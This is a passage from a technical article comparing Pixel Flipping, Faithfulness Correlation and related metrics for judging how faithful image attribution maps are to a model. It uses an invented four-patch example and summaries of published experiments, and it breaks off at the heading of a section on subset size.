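# Faithfulness metrics for attribution maps: Pixel Flipping, Faithfulness Correlation and SaCo compared

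## What an attribution map claims, and how removing pixels tests it

An attribution map gives each pixel or patch of an image a score for how much it mattered to one prediction by a machine-learning model. If a classifier labels a photograph "elephant", the map might give high scores to the trunk and low ones to the sky. People usually view the scores as a heatmap laid over the image. Developers use these maps to check whether a model relies on the object or on something irrelevant that tends to appear beside it, and a doctor might use one to see which region of a scan led to a diagnosis. Both uses require the map to be accurate about the model, a property researchers call faithfulness. Pixel Flipping, Faithfulness Correlation and SaCo all assess faithfulness by replacing parts of the image and measuring how the model's output changes, but they can rank different maps as best.

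*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) formally defines attribution for a model $F$ that turns an image $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ into an output between 0 and 1. An attribution is a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$ relative to a reference image $x'$, typically an all-black one. Vision transformers first cut the image into square patches, so the patch is the natural unit for them. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SaCo, uses models with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels then has 196 patches.

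### Where the maps come from

An attribution method is a procedure that produces such maps. The best-known ones work as follows.

- Plain gradients: Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, take the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and use its size as the pixel's score.
- Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the gradients along the straight line from the reference image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by how far that pixel moved. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$.
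- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP): Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, pass the output back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant, until every pixel holds a share. Negative shares count as evidence against the class.
- Grad-CAM weights the features in one of the network's top layers by the gradient for the explained class.
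- Attention rollout applies to transformers. It combines, across all layers, the attention scores that govern how much information each patch takes from every other.
- TransMM, from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiplies attention scores by their gradients for the explained class, discards the negative products, averages the rest within each layer and accumulates the result over layers.
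- Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how far the output falls, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013).
- Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A patch's value is the change in output when that patch joins the image, averaged over every order in which the patches could join.

These quantities differ, so the maps do too, sometimes by a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

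Some of that disagreement doesn't come from a mistake. For a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, Integrated Gradients splits the credit equally when the reference point is (0, 0) but gives it all to the second input when the reference point is (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey point out that both answers are correct, because changing the reference point changes the question.

Other cases look more like a defect. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient map gives the input no credit, although the whole output depends on it.

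### Faithful and plausible are different things

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They argue that choosing an explanation because it looks right tests plausibility, when the property that matters is faithfulness. Their subject is language models, but the distinction also applies to images. Suppose a classifier recognizes an elephant by relying on the savannah grass around it. A map that highlights the elephant is plausible, but the faithful map highlights the grass, even though it looks wrong to people.

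An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model when it is right and do better at their task, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model decided.

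Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, measure a heatmap's readability by its file size, reasoning that people find simpler pictures easier to understand. For one network, occlusion maps averaged 698 bytes and Integrated Gradients maps 5,795. The occlusion maps may well be easier to read, but their smaller size is not evidence that they describe the model correctly.

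Attribution maps for an ordinary trained network can't be checked against a correct map, because nobody has one. Samek and colleagues consider such "ground truth" explanations generally impossible to collect, since an expert would first have to understand how the network decides, which is what the map is meant to explain. Engineers can inspect all of the network's millions of weights, but they can't simply read from them how much each patch mattered.

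Human annotations are a poor way to test an attribution map. One common test computes the share of the attribution that falls inside a box drawn around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the surroundings may also contribute to the prediction. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, Integrated Gradients also assigns attribution to pixels on the leaf. The map could be wrong, or the classifier could be using leaves to recognise butterflies, and the test gives the same score in both cases.

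Researchers therefore rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, notes that the resulting conclusions vary across tasks and models.

### The shared recipe: remove and measure

The usual proxy treats the map as a set of claims about the model and then runs the model to check them. Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasing parts of the input as a stress test of this kind. For images it goes like this:

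1. Choose a set $S$ of pixels or patches.
2. Replace them with a fill value, such as black or the image's mean colour.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record the score drop, $\Delta(S) = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})$, where $s$ is the model's output for the explained class and $x^{\setminus S}$ is the image with $S$ replaced.
4. Compare the score drop with the scores that the map gives to $S$.

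The fourth step is difficult because the same numbers can be read in several ways. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) lists several of them. The numbers might predict how much the output changes when each part changes, only rank the parts, or only pick out a set of important parts, in which case their exact values don't matter. Wu and colleagues adopt a demanding reading, in which higher-scored pixels should affect the prediction more and a wider gap between two groups' scores should go with a wider gap between their effects. A map that ranks the pixels correctly can still fail the second requirement.

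The other steps also leave choices open, beginning with which sets of pixels to remove. An image of 196 patches has about $10^{59}$ subsets, so every metric samples a tiny fraction of them. Pixel Flipping removes pixels cumulatively in the map's order, Faithfulness Correlation draws random subsets of a fixed size, and SaCo removes equal-sized groups one at a time.

The result also depends on the fill value. Researchers use black, the mean colour, blur, noise or content from a generative model, and none is neutral. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives an example with handwritten digits, where the background pixels are zero. The gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9, so a classifier ought to depend on it. But filling the gap with zeros leaves the image unchanged, so the score drop is exactly 0.

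The same paper shows that the fill value can decide which map scores better. Covert and colleagues compared two Shapley maps on 100 digits by removing the most important pixels first and measuring how much the model's error grew, with a larger increase counting as better. One map had used zeros for missing pixels, and the other had used a surrogate, a second network that imitates the model's predictions on incomplete images. When the test filled with zeros, the zero-based map scored 10.29 and the surrogate-based map 4.44. When the test used the surrogate, the scores were 0.47 and 3.15. Each map scored better than the other when the test handled missing pixels the way that map had, which is a serious problem for using such a test to compare maps impartially.

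A crudely altered image may also be unlike anything in the training data, so part of the score drop may reflect the damage itself. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they found no empirical test that could separate this artefact from a fault in the model or in the attribution method.

Another choice, easier to overlook, is which output to record. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then uses the softmax function to convert the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The probability of one class therefore depends on the logits of all the others. Simonyan and colleagues faced this problem when they generated images to maximise a class. Its probability can rise just because the other classes' logits fall, so they used the logit instead.

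Removing pixels can also lower a class's logit while raising its probability. Suppose two classes have logits 4 and 2, which gives the first a probability of 0.88. If removing a patch lowers the logits to 3 and 0, the first class's probability rises to 0.95. The patch then supported the prediction according to the logit but counted against it according to the probability. Wu and colleagues use the probability in SaCo, while Sarpong and Commey define attributions for the logit.

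Finally, a metric combines the many score drops into one number. It can average them along the removal run, correlate them with summed attributions, or count correctly ordered pairs. Averaging uses the map only to decide the order of removal. Correlation depends on the sizes of the attributions, and so does counting if each pair is weighted by the difference between its attributions.

All these variants assume that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify in work on heatmaps but do not endorse. When the parts do not contribute independently, the drop in the model's score from removing a set of them differs from the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, and no single list of attribution scores can match every removal.

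### An image with four patches

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. An image has four patches, and the model's score for the explained class is 1. Removing patch 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 0.06, 0.04, 0.30 or 0.10, respectively. For larger sets the drops add up, except that removing patches 1 and 2 together lowers it by an extra 0.50. These two patches are redundant, meaning they carry the same evidence. They might show an animal's two ears, either of which is enough for the classifier.

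So removing patches 3 and 4 lowers the score by 0.40, removing 1 and 3 lowers it by 0.36, and removing 1 and 2 lowers it by 0.06 + 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.60. Removing all four lowers it by 1.00, to 0. With only 16 subsets, every score drop is known, and the example ignores any problems caused by the fill value.

Here are three attribution maps of this image.

| Patch | Score drop when removed alone | Map A | Map B | Map C |
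|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Total | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Map A consists of the Shapley values. In half of all removal orders, patch 1 goes before patch 2, and removing it lowers the model's output by 0.06. In the other half, patch 2 is already gone, and removing patch 1 lowers the output by 0.56. The average is 0.31. For patch 2, the two drops are 0.04 and 0.54, which average 0.29. (The usual definition adds patches instead of removing them, but reversing every order gives the same average.) The two patches split the extra 0.50 evenly. This follows from the symmetry axiom, which Sarpong and Commey list among the foundations of the Shapley value and which gives interchangeable players equal credit.

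Occlusion would produce map B, which records how much the score drops when each patch alone is removed. All four numbers are exactly correct as measurements of that drop. They add up to only half of the model's score because when one of the redundant patches is removed, the other makes up for it. A reader of map B would think patches 1 and 2 were the least important in the image, while a reader of map A would rank patch 1 first and patch 2 almost level with patch 3.

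No attribution method produced map C. It assigns nearly all the attribution to patch 1 and almost none to patch 3, even though removing patch 3 alone lowers the model's output more than removing any other single patch. It does rank patches 1 and 2 highest, and removing that pair lowers the output more than removing any other pair. But 0.97 is far too high as an amount for patch 1, because removing that patch never lowers the output by more than 0.56, whatever else is missing from the image.

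## Pixel Flipping: removing pixels in order of importance

Pixel Flipping tests a map by removing the highest-scored pixels first and measuring how fast the model's output for the explained class falls. If those pixels really matter most to the model, the output should fall early. The procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels or patches from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked ones with the fill value, run the model and record its output.
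3. Replace the next ones as well, without restoring the earlier ones, and record the output again. Continue until the whole image, or some chosen share of it, is gone.
4. Plot the outputs against the fraction removed and take the area under the curve.

Let $y_0$ be the output on the original image and $y_k$ the output after $k$ of $L$ removal steps. The trapezoid rule gives the area as

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{y_{k-1}+y_k}{2}.$$

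Lower is better. Many papers instead report the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average score drop:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(y_0-y_k\right).$$

Here, a higher score is better. Some papers leave out the $k=0$ term, which is always zero, and divide by $L$. If every run ends with the whole image replaced, all maps of that image share the same $y_0$ and $y_L$, and the two formulas rank them identically. If the runs stop early, $y_L$ differs between maps. Because $y_L$ has half the weight of the intermediate outputs in the AUC but full weight in the AOPC, the two formulas can then rank maps with similar scores differently.

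For the image with four patches, the three maps give these runs:

| Map | Removal order | Original | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.545 |
| B | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.585 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.485 |

For map A, the calculation is 0.25 × (0.97 + 0.79 + 0.37 + 0.05) = 0.545, where each number in the brackets is the average of two neighbouring outputs. Map C ranks first, followed by A and then B. AOPC gives the same ranking, with scores of 0.512, 0.464 and 0.432.

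Across all 24 possible removal orders, the best area is 0.485, the worst is 0.720 and the average is 0.604. Map C gets the best area even though its numbers are made up. Map B's numbers are exact measurements of the effect of removing each patch alone, but it does only slightly better than a random order does on average.

### The founding experiments

The name comes from an experiment that Bach and colleagues ran on their own method, LRP, in 2015. They used handwritten digits, with white pixels coded as −1 and black ones as 1, and a network that classified 99.2% of them correctly. They flipped a pixel between white and black by multiplying it by −1. This avoids the problem with zero filling described earlier, because flipping the pixels in the gap at the top of a 4 draws a stroke there.

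The test images were 1,011 threes and 983 fours. When Bach and colleagues flipped the pixels with the highest LRP scores first, the output for the correct digit fell sharply, and the threes turned into eights. When they started with the pixels scored closest to zero, the output fell very slowly. Flipping only high-scored background pixels also made the output fall fast, which supported the map's treatment of empty space as evidence. They called the analysis "semi-quantitative" and reported it mostly as plots. They also warned that photographs would need other fills, because a grey box that hides a flower would not hide a grey road.

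Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned this into a general metric. They introduced AOPC and the name "most relevant first" for the removal order. Instead of flipping single pixels, they filled squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, reasoning that a region is relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They removed 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated each run 10 times to average out the randomness. They compared LRP, plain gradients and deconvolution, which projects a network's activations back onto the pixels. They used 5,040 images each from ILSVRC2012, which mostly shows objects, and the scene collections SUN397 and MIT Places.

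LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came closest to it. Plain gradients scored below a random removal order on SUN397 but beat it, at least initially, on MIT Places, although the classifier was the same. Samek and colleagues point out that the classifier was trained on MIT Places photographs, so its gradients may be less meaningful for the SUN397 images, which lay outside its training data.

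All five researchers had also worked on LRP, and they expected readers to suspect that their test favoured it. They replied that ranking pixels by relevance is a different requirement from LRP's rule of keeping total relevance constant. That is a fair answer about the formula, but the experiment used only one way of filling in removed pixels, and another might have changed which method won.

### Removing the least relevant first, and adding pixels back

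The test can also remove pixels in reverse order, starting with the least relevant. A good map should then keep the output high for as long as possible, so a larger area under the curve is better. Researchers who work on text usually call the AOPC comprehensiveness when the most relevant features are removed first and sufficiency when the least relevant are removed first.

Reversing the removal order in the example changes which map scores best. Map A scores 0.705, map C 0.640 and map B 0.540. Map A ranks the redundant patches 1 and 2 apart, so the reversed run removes patch 2 early, which lowers the output only slightly, and removes patch 1 last. Map B ranks both at the bottom, so the reversed run removes them first, and the output falls to 0.40 after two steps. Map B therefore scores below the random average of 0.604, which is the same in both directions. Studies of agreement between metrics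 have also found such reversals between removal orders on real models.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced deletion and insertion, now the most widely used versions of Pixel Flipping. Deletion is Pixel Flipping with a constant fill. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, most important first, so a larger area under the curve is better. If insertion used the same fill as deletion, it would produce the same images as a least-relevant-first deletion run, in reverse order, and the areas would be equal. *RISE* uses blur for insertion to reduce the risk that, for example, an oval region restored onto a plain canvas is classified as a balloon. It doesn't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail of a small blurred region from its surroundings.

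RISE itself is an attribution method that averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the model's output on the masked image. On the image classifier ResNet50, it had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727. Both were better than the scores for Grad-CAM (0.123 and 0.677), occlusion (0.142 and 0.662) and LIME (0.122 and 0.694), which fits a simple linear model to the outputs on altered images.

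The two tests don't always agree. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues that deletion favours maps that pick out a few regions sharply, whereas insertion favours more spread-out maps, which also add secondary evidence early. In its experiments, RISE did best on insertion, but the paper's own attribution method did best on deletion. The paper prefers deletion as a test because it starts from the real image, which resembles the data the model was trained on, while insertion starts far from such data.

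A common compromise is to subtract one area from the other. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, reports the area between the two removal curves alongside a random-order control. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses insertion minus deletion. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does the equivalent for text, removing at most 20% of the input, and notes that random orders should then score close to zero. In the four-patch example, the difference is 0.160 for map A, 0.155 for map C and −0.045 for map B. This shows that B is no better than random, but it barely separates A from C, even though one contains Shapley values and the other made-up numbers.

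### Only the order counts

Pixel Flipping uses only the ranking of the attributions. Squaring the positive scores, halving them or adding 10 to each doesn't change the result as long as the order stays the same. Patch 1's score in map C could be 0.97 or 0.03, and the map would still get 0.485.

Conversely, a small error can change the area when two patches have nearly equal scores. Map A gives patch 1 a score of 0.31 and patch 3 a score of 0.30. If a slightly noisy estimate gave patch 3 a score of 0.32, the order would become 3, 1, 2, 4 and the area would fall from 0.545 to 0.485, the same as for map C. An error of 0.02 in one patch can therefore change the area more than an error of 0.9 in another.

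Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, consider this blindness to size a fault. They prove that adding a constant to a whole map can't change its deletion or insertion score, even though it changes the ratios between pixels and gives credit to pixels that had none. Their remedy is a penalty at each step of the run. For deletion it is

$$P_k = \left|\,y_k - (1 - D_k)\,\right|,$$

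where $y_k$ is now the output rescaled to run from 1 down to 0, and $D_k$ is the share of the map's total attribution removed so far. They add the average penalty to the deletion area. For insertion they compare the output with the share of attribution restored, and subtract the average penalty from the area.

In the example, map C receives the largest penalty because the first removal takes away 97% of its attribution but lowers the output by only 6%. The average penalties are 0.125 for A, 0.290 for B and 0.350 for C, which bring the deletion scores to 0.670, 0.875 and 0.835, so map A now ranks first. Map B's penalty is also large, because the penalty assumes that attributions should add up along the run, and with redundant patches B's do not. Walker and colleagues also cap the penalised curve at 1. With that cap, A and C tie at 0.6225, because most of C's penalty falls on a step where its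 curve is already near the cap.

Walker and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a warplane. On plain insertion, a variant of Integrated Gradients with attribution scattered over the image scored 0.992, while a much cleaner map from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, scored 0.975. With the penalty, the scores fell to 0.809 and 0.908. They count this reversal as a correction, although they judge the scattered attribution to be noise by how it looks.

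They also measured how consistently each metric ranks three kinds of map across 5,000 images, using Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 if the ranking is the same on every image. With ResNet101 on ImageNet, alpha was 0.378 for plain deletion and 0.678 for the penalised version. The penalised ranking is therefore more consistent, but not necessarily correct, since a metric that simply gave tidy maps higher scores would also be consistent.

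Other researchers report additional measures alongside the order-based score. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) adds two correlation scores, one for deletion and one for insertion, and a sparsity measure, which is the ratio of a map's maximum to its mean. Sparsity, like file size, describes the map and not the model.

### Early removals dominate

The area formula also gives the steps very unequal weights. Write $d_j = y_{j-1} - y_j$ for the drop at step $j$. A drop at an early step lowers every later point on the curve, so rearranging the sum gives

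$$\mathrm{AUC} = y_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{L-j+\tfrac{1}{2}}{L}\,d_j .$$

With four patches, the weights are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. With 196 patches removed one at a time, a drop at the first step counts 391 times as much as an equal drop at the last.

This explains the example, where every map's drops add up to 1 and only their timing differs. The largest drop, 0.54, comes when the second of the redundant patches is removed, which is step 2 for map C, step 3 for map A and step 4 for map B. Map B has the largest first drop, 0.30, but that doesn't make up for the 0.54 drop coming last.

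The weighting is reasonable for some purposes. Samek and colleagues say they are interested in the highly relevant regions and that the sorting of the rest isn't important. They stopped after removing 15.7% of the image, which gave most of the ranking no weight. That may be enough for a user who wants to know where the main evidence lies. Someone checking whether a model ignores a hospital's logo in the corner of a scan also needs the low scores to be right, and removing the most relevant pixels first tests those scores very little.

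Even a run that removes every patch tests the low-ranked ones only after the higher-ranked ones are gone. Map B gives patch 2 a score of 0.04, which is exactly the drop caused by removing it from the intact image. Pixel Flipping removes it only after the other three patches, when the drop is 0.54. On a real photograph, the image is almost entirely fill by the time the last patches are removed, so their drops reflect the model's behaviour on a nearly blank picture.

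Pixels with negative scores are affected most. Removing one should raise the output, but Pixel Flipping removes them last. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, study this in a related test that retrains the model after each removal. They find that the negative pixels left in the image often carry a lot of information about the class, enough to make good maps look bad. One of their remedies is to rank pixels by the absolute size of their scores. In Pixel Flipping, this would test strongly negative pixels early. But removing them could raise the output while removing positive pixels lowers it, and the area under the curve would mix the two effects.

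The size of the removal step matters too, because two rankings that differ only within a step get the same score. *RISE* makes the number of pixels per step a setting. A few hundred steps are fine for most photographs. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) deals with images so large that the evidence can cover less than 0.01% of them. With equal steps, the first removal takes out all of the evidence, and the curve can't show whether the map ranked it first or just near the top. The paper therefore plots the output against the logarithm of the fraction removed, which spreads out the start of the run and deliberately gives the earliest removals even more weight.

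### Raw areas are not comparable between models

A Pixel Flipping score also depends on the model, even when the map is perfect. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt et al., 2024) shows this with two linear models of four inputs, all equal to 1. One model has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The correct attributions are the weights, because the models are linear and every input is 1. Removing the inputs in the correct order gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second (leaving out the $k=0$ term). The second model relies on fewer inputs, so its output falls sooner.

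Interactions between inputs can matter even more. One of their models needs either input of each pair, and another needs both. Over all possible orders, the AOPC ranges from 0.325 to 0.600 for the first model and from 0.650 to 0.925 for the second, so the worst map of the second model scores higher than the best map of the first.

Trained networks show the same spread. On short restaurant and business reviews, where Edin and colleagues could try every order of removing the words, the highest achievable AOPC was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Their solution is to rescale each score between the limits for that model and input:

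$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}} .$$

In the four-patch example, this gives 0.74 for map A, 0.57 for B and 1 for C. Rescaling can't change the ranking for a single image and model. It could change rankings of attribution methods based on averages over many images, but in the experiments it mostly didn't. Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after rescaling with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings. Across five text datasets and both removal orders, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99 for rankings of attribution methods. For rankings of models, it fell as low as 0.25. They conclude that rescaling is unnecessary for comparing methods on one model but essential for comparing models, and list eleven published studies that compared models without it.

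Finding the exact limits requires trying every removal order, which is infeasible beyond a dozen or so inputs. Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with beam search, which builds up orders one removal at a time and keeps only the $B$ best at each stage. This takes about $BN^2$ runs of the model for $N$ inputs. For one image of 196 patches, their usual setting of $B=5$ would take about 190,000 runs, compared with 196 for plain AOPC, and one of their datasets needed $B=1000$. Their experiments were all on text, so how well the approximation works for images remains unknown.

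Other corrections need less computation. Cai and colleagues mention a 2025 proposal to adjust AOPC for the model's original confidence, which removes one distortion, because a probability that starts at 0.5 can't drop by more than 0.5. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) compares each map's score with the score of its opposite. For a metric that uses only the order, the natural opposite is the reversed ranking, so the correction would need just one more removal run. It measures how much the ranking achieves on this model, but not how much a better ranking could have achieved.

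Early papers compared raw scores between models. Samek and colleagues found that AOPC rose with accuracy as a network trained, and suggested using it to judge networks without labelled data. Petsiuk and colleagues remarked that scores were better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, an older and less accurate classifier, and found this intuitive. Their insertion scores were better on ResNet50, but all four methods had better deletion scores on VGG16.

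In *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on small photographs in three ways and applied Pixel Flipping to its Grad-CAM maps. The areas were 0.37 for standard training, 0.27 for contrastive training, which teaches a network to place images of the same class close together, and 0.32 for a variant of it. These are presumably areas under the output, because the authors treat lower as better, although their printed formula takes the area under the score drop, for which higher would be better. They conclude that contrastive training tends to produce more faithful maps. Without the limits for each network, the gap between 0.37 and 0.27 could equally reflect how many pixels each one relies on. Arrighi and colleagues also raise the possibility that the maps from standard training are no less faithful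 and the contrastive networks cope better with damaged images, which would make Pixel Flipping more reliable on them.

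## Faithfulness Correlation: comparing summed attributions with output changes

Faithfulness Correlation uses the sizes of the attributions, which Pixel Flipping ignores. It removes many random sets of pixels, all of the same size, and checks whether the sets with more attribution cause larger score drops. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as

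$$\mu_F = \operatorname*{corr}_{|S|=n}\left(\sum_{i\in S} a_i,\;\; f(x)-f\!\left(x_{[S=\bar{x}]}\right)\right).$$

Let $x$ be an image with $d$ pixels or patches, $a_i$ the attribution of part $i$, and $f$ the model's output for the explained class. For a set $S$ of $n$ parts, $x_{[S=\bar{x}]}$ is the image with those parts replaced by the fill value $\bar{x}$, and the score drop is $\Delta(S) = f(x) - f(x_{[S=\bar{x}]})$. Faithfulness Correlation is the Pearson correlation between the summed attributions $\sum_{i \in S} a_i$ and $\Delta(S)$ over all sets of size $n$. It is 1 if the sums and drops lie on a rising straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

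Bhatt and colleagues want the drop in the model's output to be proportional to the summed attribution. Correlation is a weaker test, because any rising straight line gets a correlation of 1, even if it doesn't pass through the origin.

Nobody can try every set on a real image, so in practice the metric works on a sample:

1. Draw $n$ pixels at random and add up their attributions.
2. Replace them with the fill value, run the model and record the score drop.
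3. Repeat this $k$ times, usually 100 or more.
4. Compute the correlation between the $k$ sums and the $k$ drops, then average over images.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) introduced a closely related property, Sensitivity-n, before Faithfulness Correlation was proposed. A map has this property if its summed attributions equal the score drop for every set of $n$ features. The methods the paper studied have it at every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly. The paper therefore measured the correlation between the summed attributions and the score drops, using 100 random sets for each of many values of $n$, whereas Bhatt and colleagues fix one value.

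The settings vary widely between users. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, currently defaults to 100 draws of 224 pixels with a black fill. *VARSHAP* (2025) used 100 draws of 6 features on tabular data. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) removed random areas covering 20% of the image. DEEL's *mu fidelity*, a version for larger images, cuts the image into a grid of 9 by 9 cells and by default replaces 20% of the image in each of 200 draws. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) identifies at least three such choices in any faithfulness metric and warns that they let researchers pick settings that favour a preferred method.

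### The original experiments

Bhatt and colleagues reported faithfulness scores only for tabular data: census records (Adult), flower measurements (Iris) and hospital records for predicting sepsis (MIMIC). They replaced each removed feature with either zero or its average in the training data. Each cell below gives the score with the zero fill, then with the average fill.

| Method | Adult, n = 2 | Iris, n = 2 | MIMIC, n = 10 | MIMIC, n = 20 |
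|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.31 / 0.36 | 0.37 / 0.47 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.46 / 0.27 | 0.32 / 0.36 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.38 / 0.45 |
| Plain gradient | 0.30 / 0.53 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.37 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.38 / 0.39 | 0.27 / 0.30 | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.59 / 0.43 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 / 0.33 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.68 / 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.58 / 0.43 | 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.84 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.45 |

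SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by weighted least squares, scored highest on the two smaller datasets with either fill. On MIMIC, the best method depended on the fill. With sets of 20, the plain gradient scored lowest with zeros (0.28) and highest with averages (0.63), while Integrated Gradients fell from 0.68 to 0.51. Set size mattered about as much. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through the network, scored 0.84 with sets of 10 and 0.43 with sets of 20.

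Bhatt and colleagues write that scores rise with subset size until the subsets are big enough to hold all informative features, but their table doesn't show this clearly. When the subset size increased from 10 to 20 on MIMIC, five of the twelve scores rose, six fell and one stayed the same.

SHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same kind of quantity, so it is also odd that they scored 0.67 and 0.32 on Iris with the zero fill. The table has no error bars, so we can't tell how much of the difference is noise. Bhatt and colleagues warn that a sample of sets may give an inaccurate estimate.

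Their description of the procedure also differs from their definition. In the description, attributions are correlated with the logits of the altered inputs, which for a single input move in the opposite direction to the score drops. Following it literally would give good maps negative correlations. Their values are mostly high and positive, which suggests that they used the drops.

### Why no map of the example can score above 0.65

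The image with four patches has only six pairs, so for $n=2$ the metric needs no sampling.

| Pair removed | Score drop | Sum in map A | Sum in map B | Sum in map C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
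| **Correlation** | | **0.65** | **0.09** | **0.27** |

Map A scores highest, followed by C and then B, whereas Pixel Flipping ranked C above A. The exaggerated 0.97 for patch 1 now lowers map C's score. If that value were 0.03, map C would score 0.52.

Map B scores low even though its sums match five of the six drops exactly, because it gives the redundant pair the smallest sum and removing that pair causes the largest drop. With so few sets, one large error is enough to lower the correlation sharply.

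Map A's 0.65 is the maximum. No map can reach 1 because of how the drops add up when the four patches are split into two pairs. There are three such splits, and each uses every patch once, so in any map the two pairs' summed attributions must add up to the same total each time. The drops add up to 0.60 + 0.40 = 1.00 for one split, but to 0.36 + 0.14 = 0.50 and 0.16 + 0.34 = 0.50 for the other two. No four attributions can reproduce this pattern, even if they are scaled or shifted.

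The mismatch accounts for 58% of the variance in the six drops. A map can explain at most the other 42%, so its correlation can be at most 0.65, the square root of 0.42. Without the redundancy, the drops would add up and map B would score 1.

So a score of 0.65 can come from a mediocre map, or from the best possible map of a model whose inputs interact. The highest achievable score on a real image is unknown, which makes raw scores hard to compare between models, as with Pixel Flipping.

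### Subset size decides which map is best

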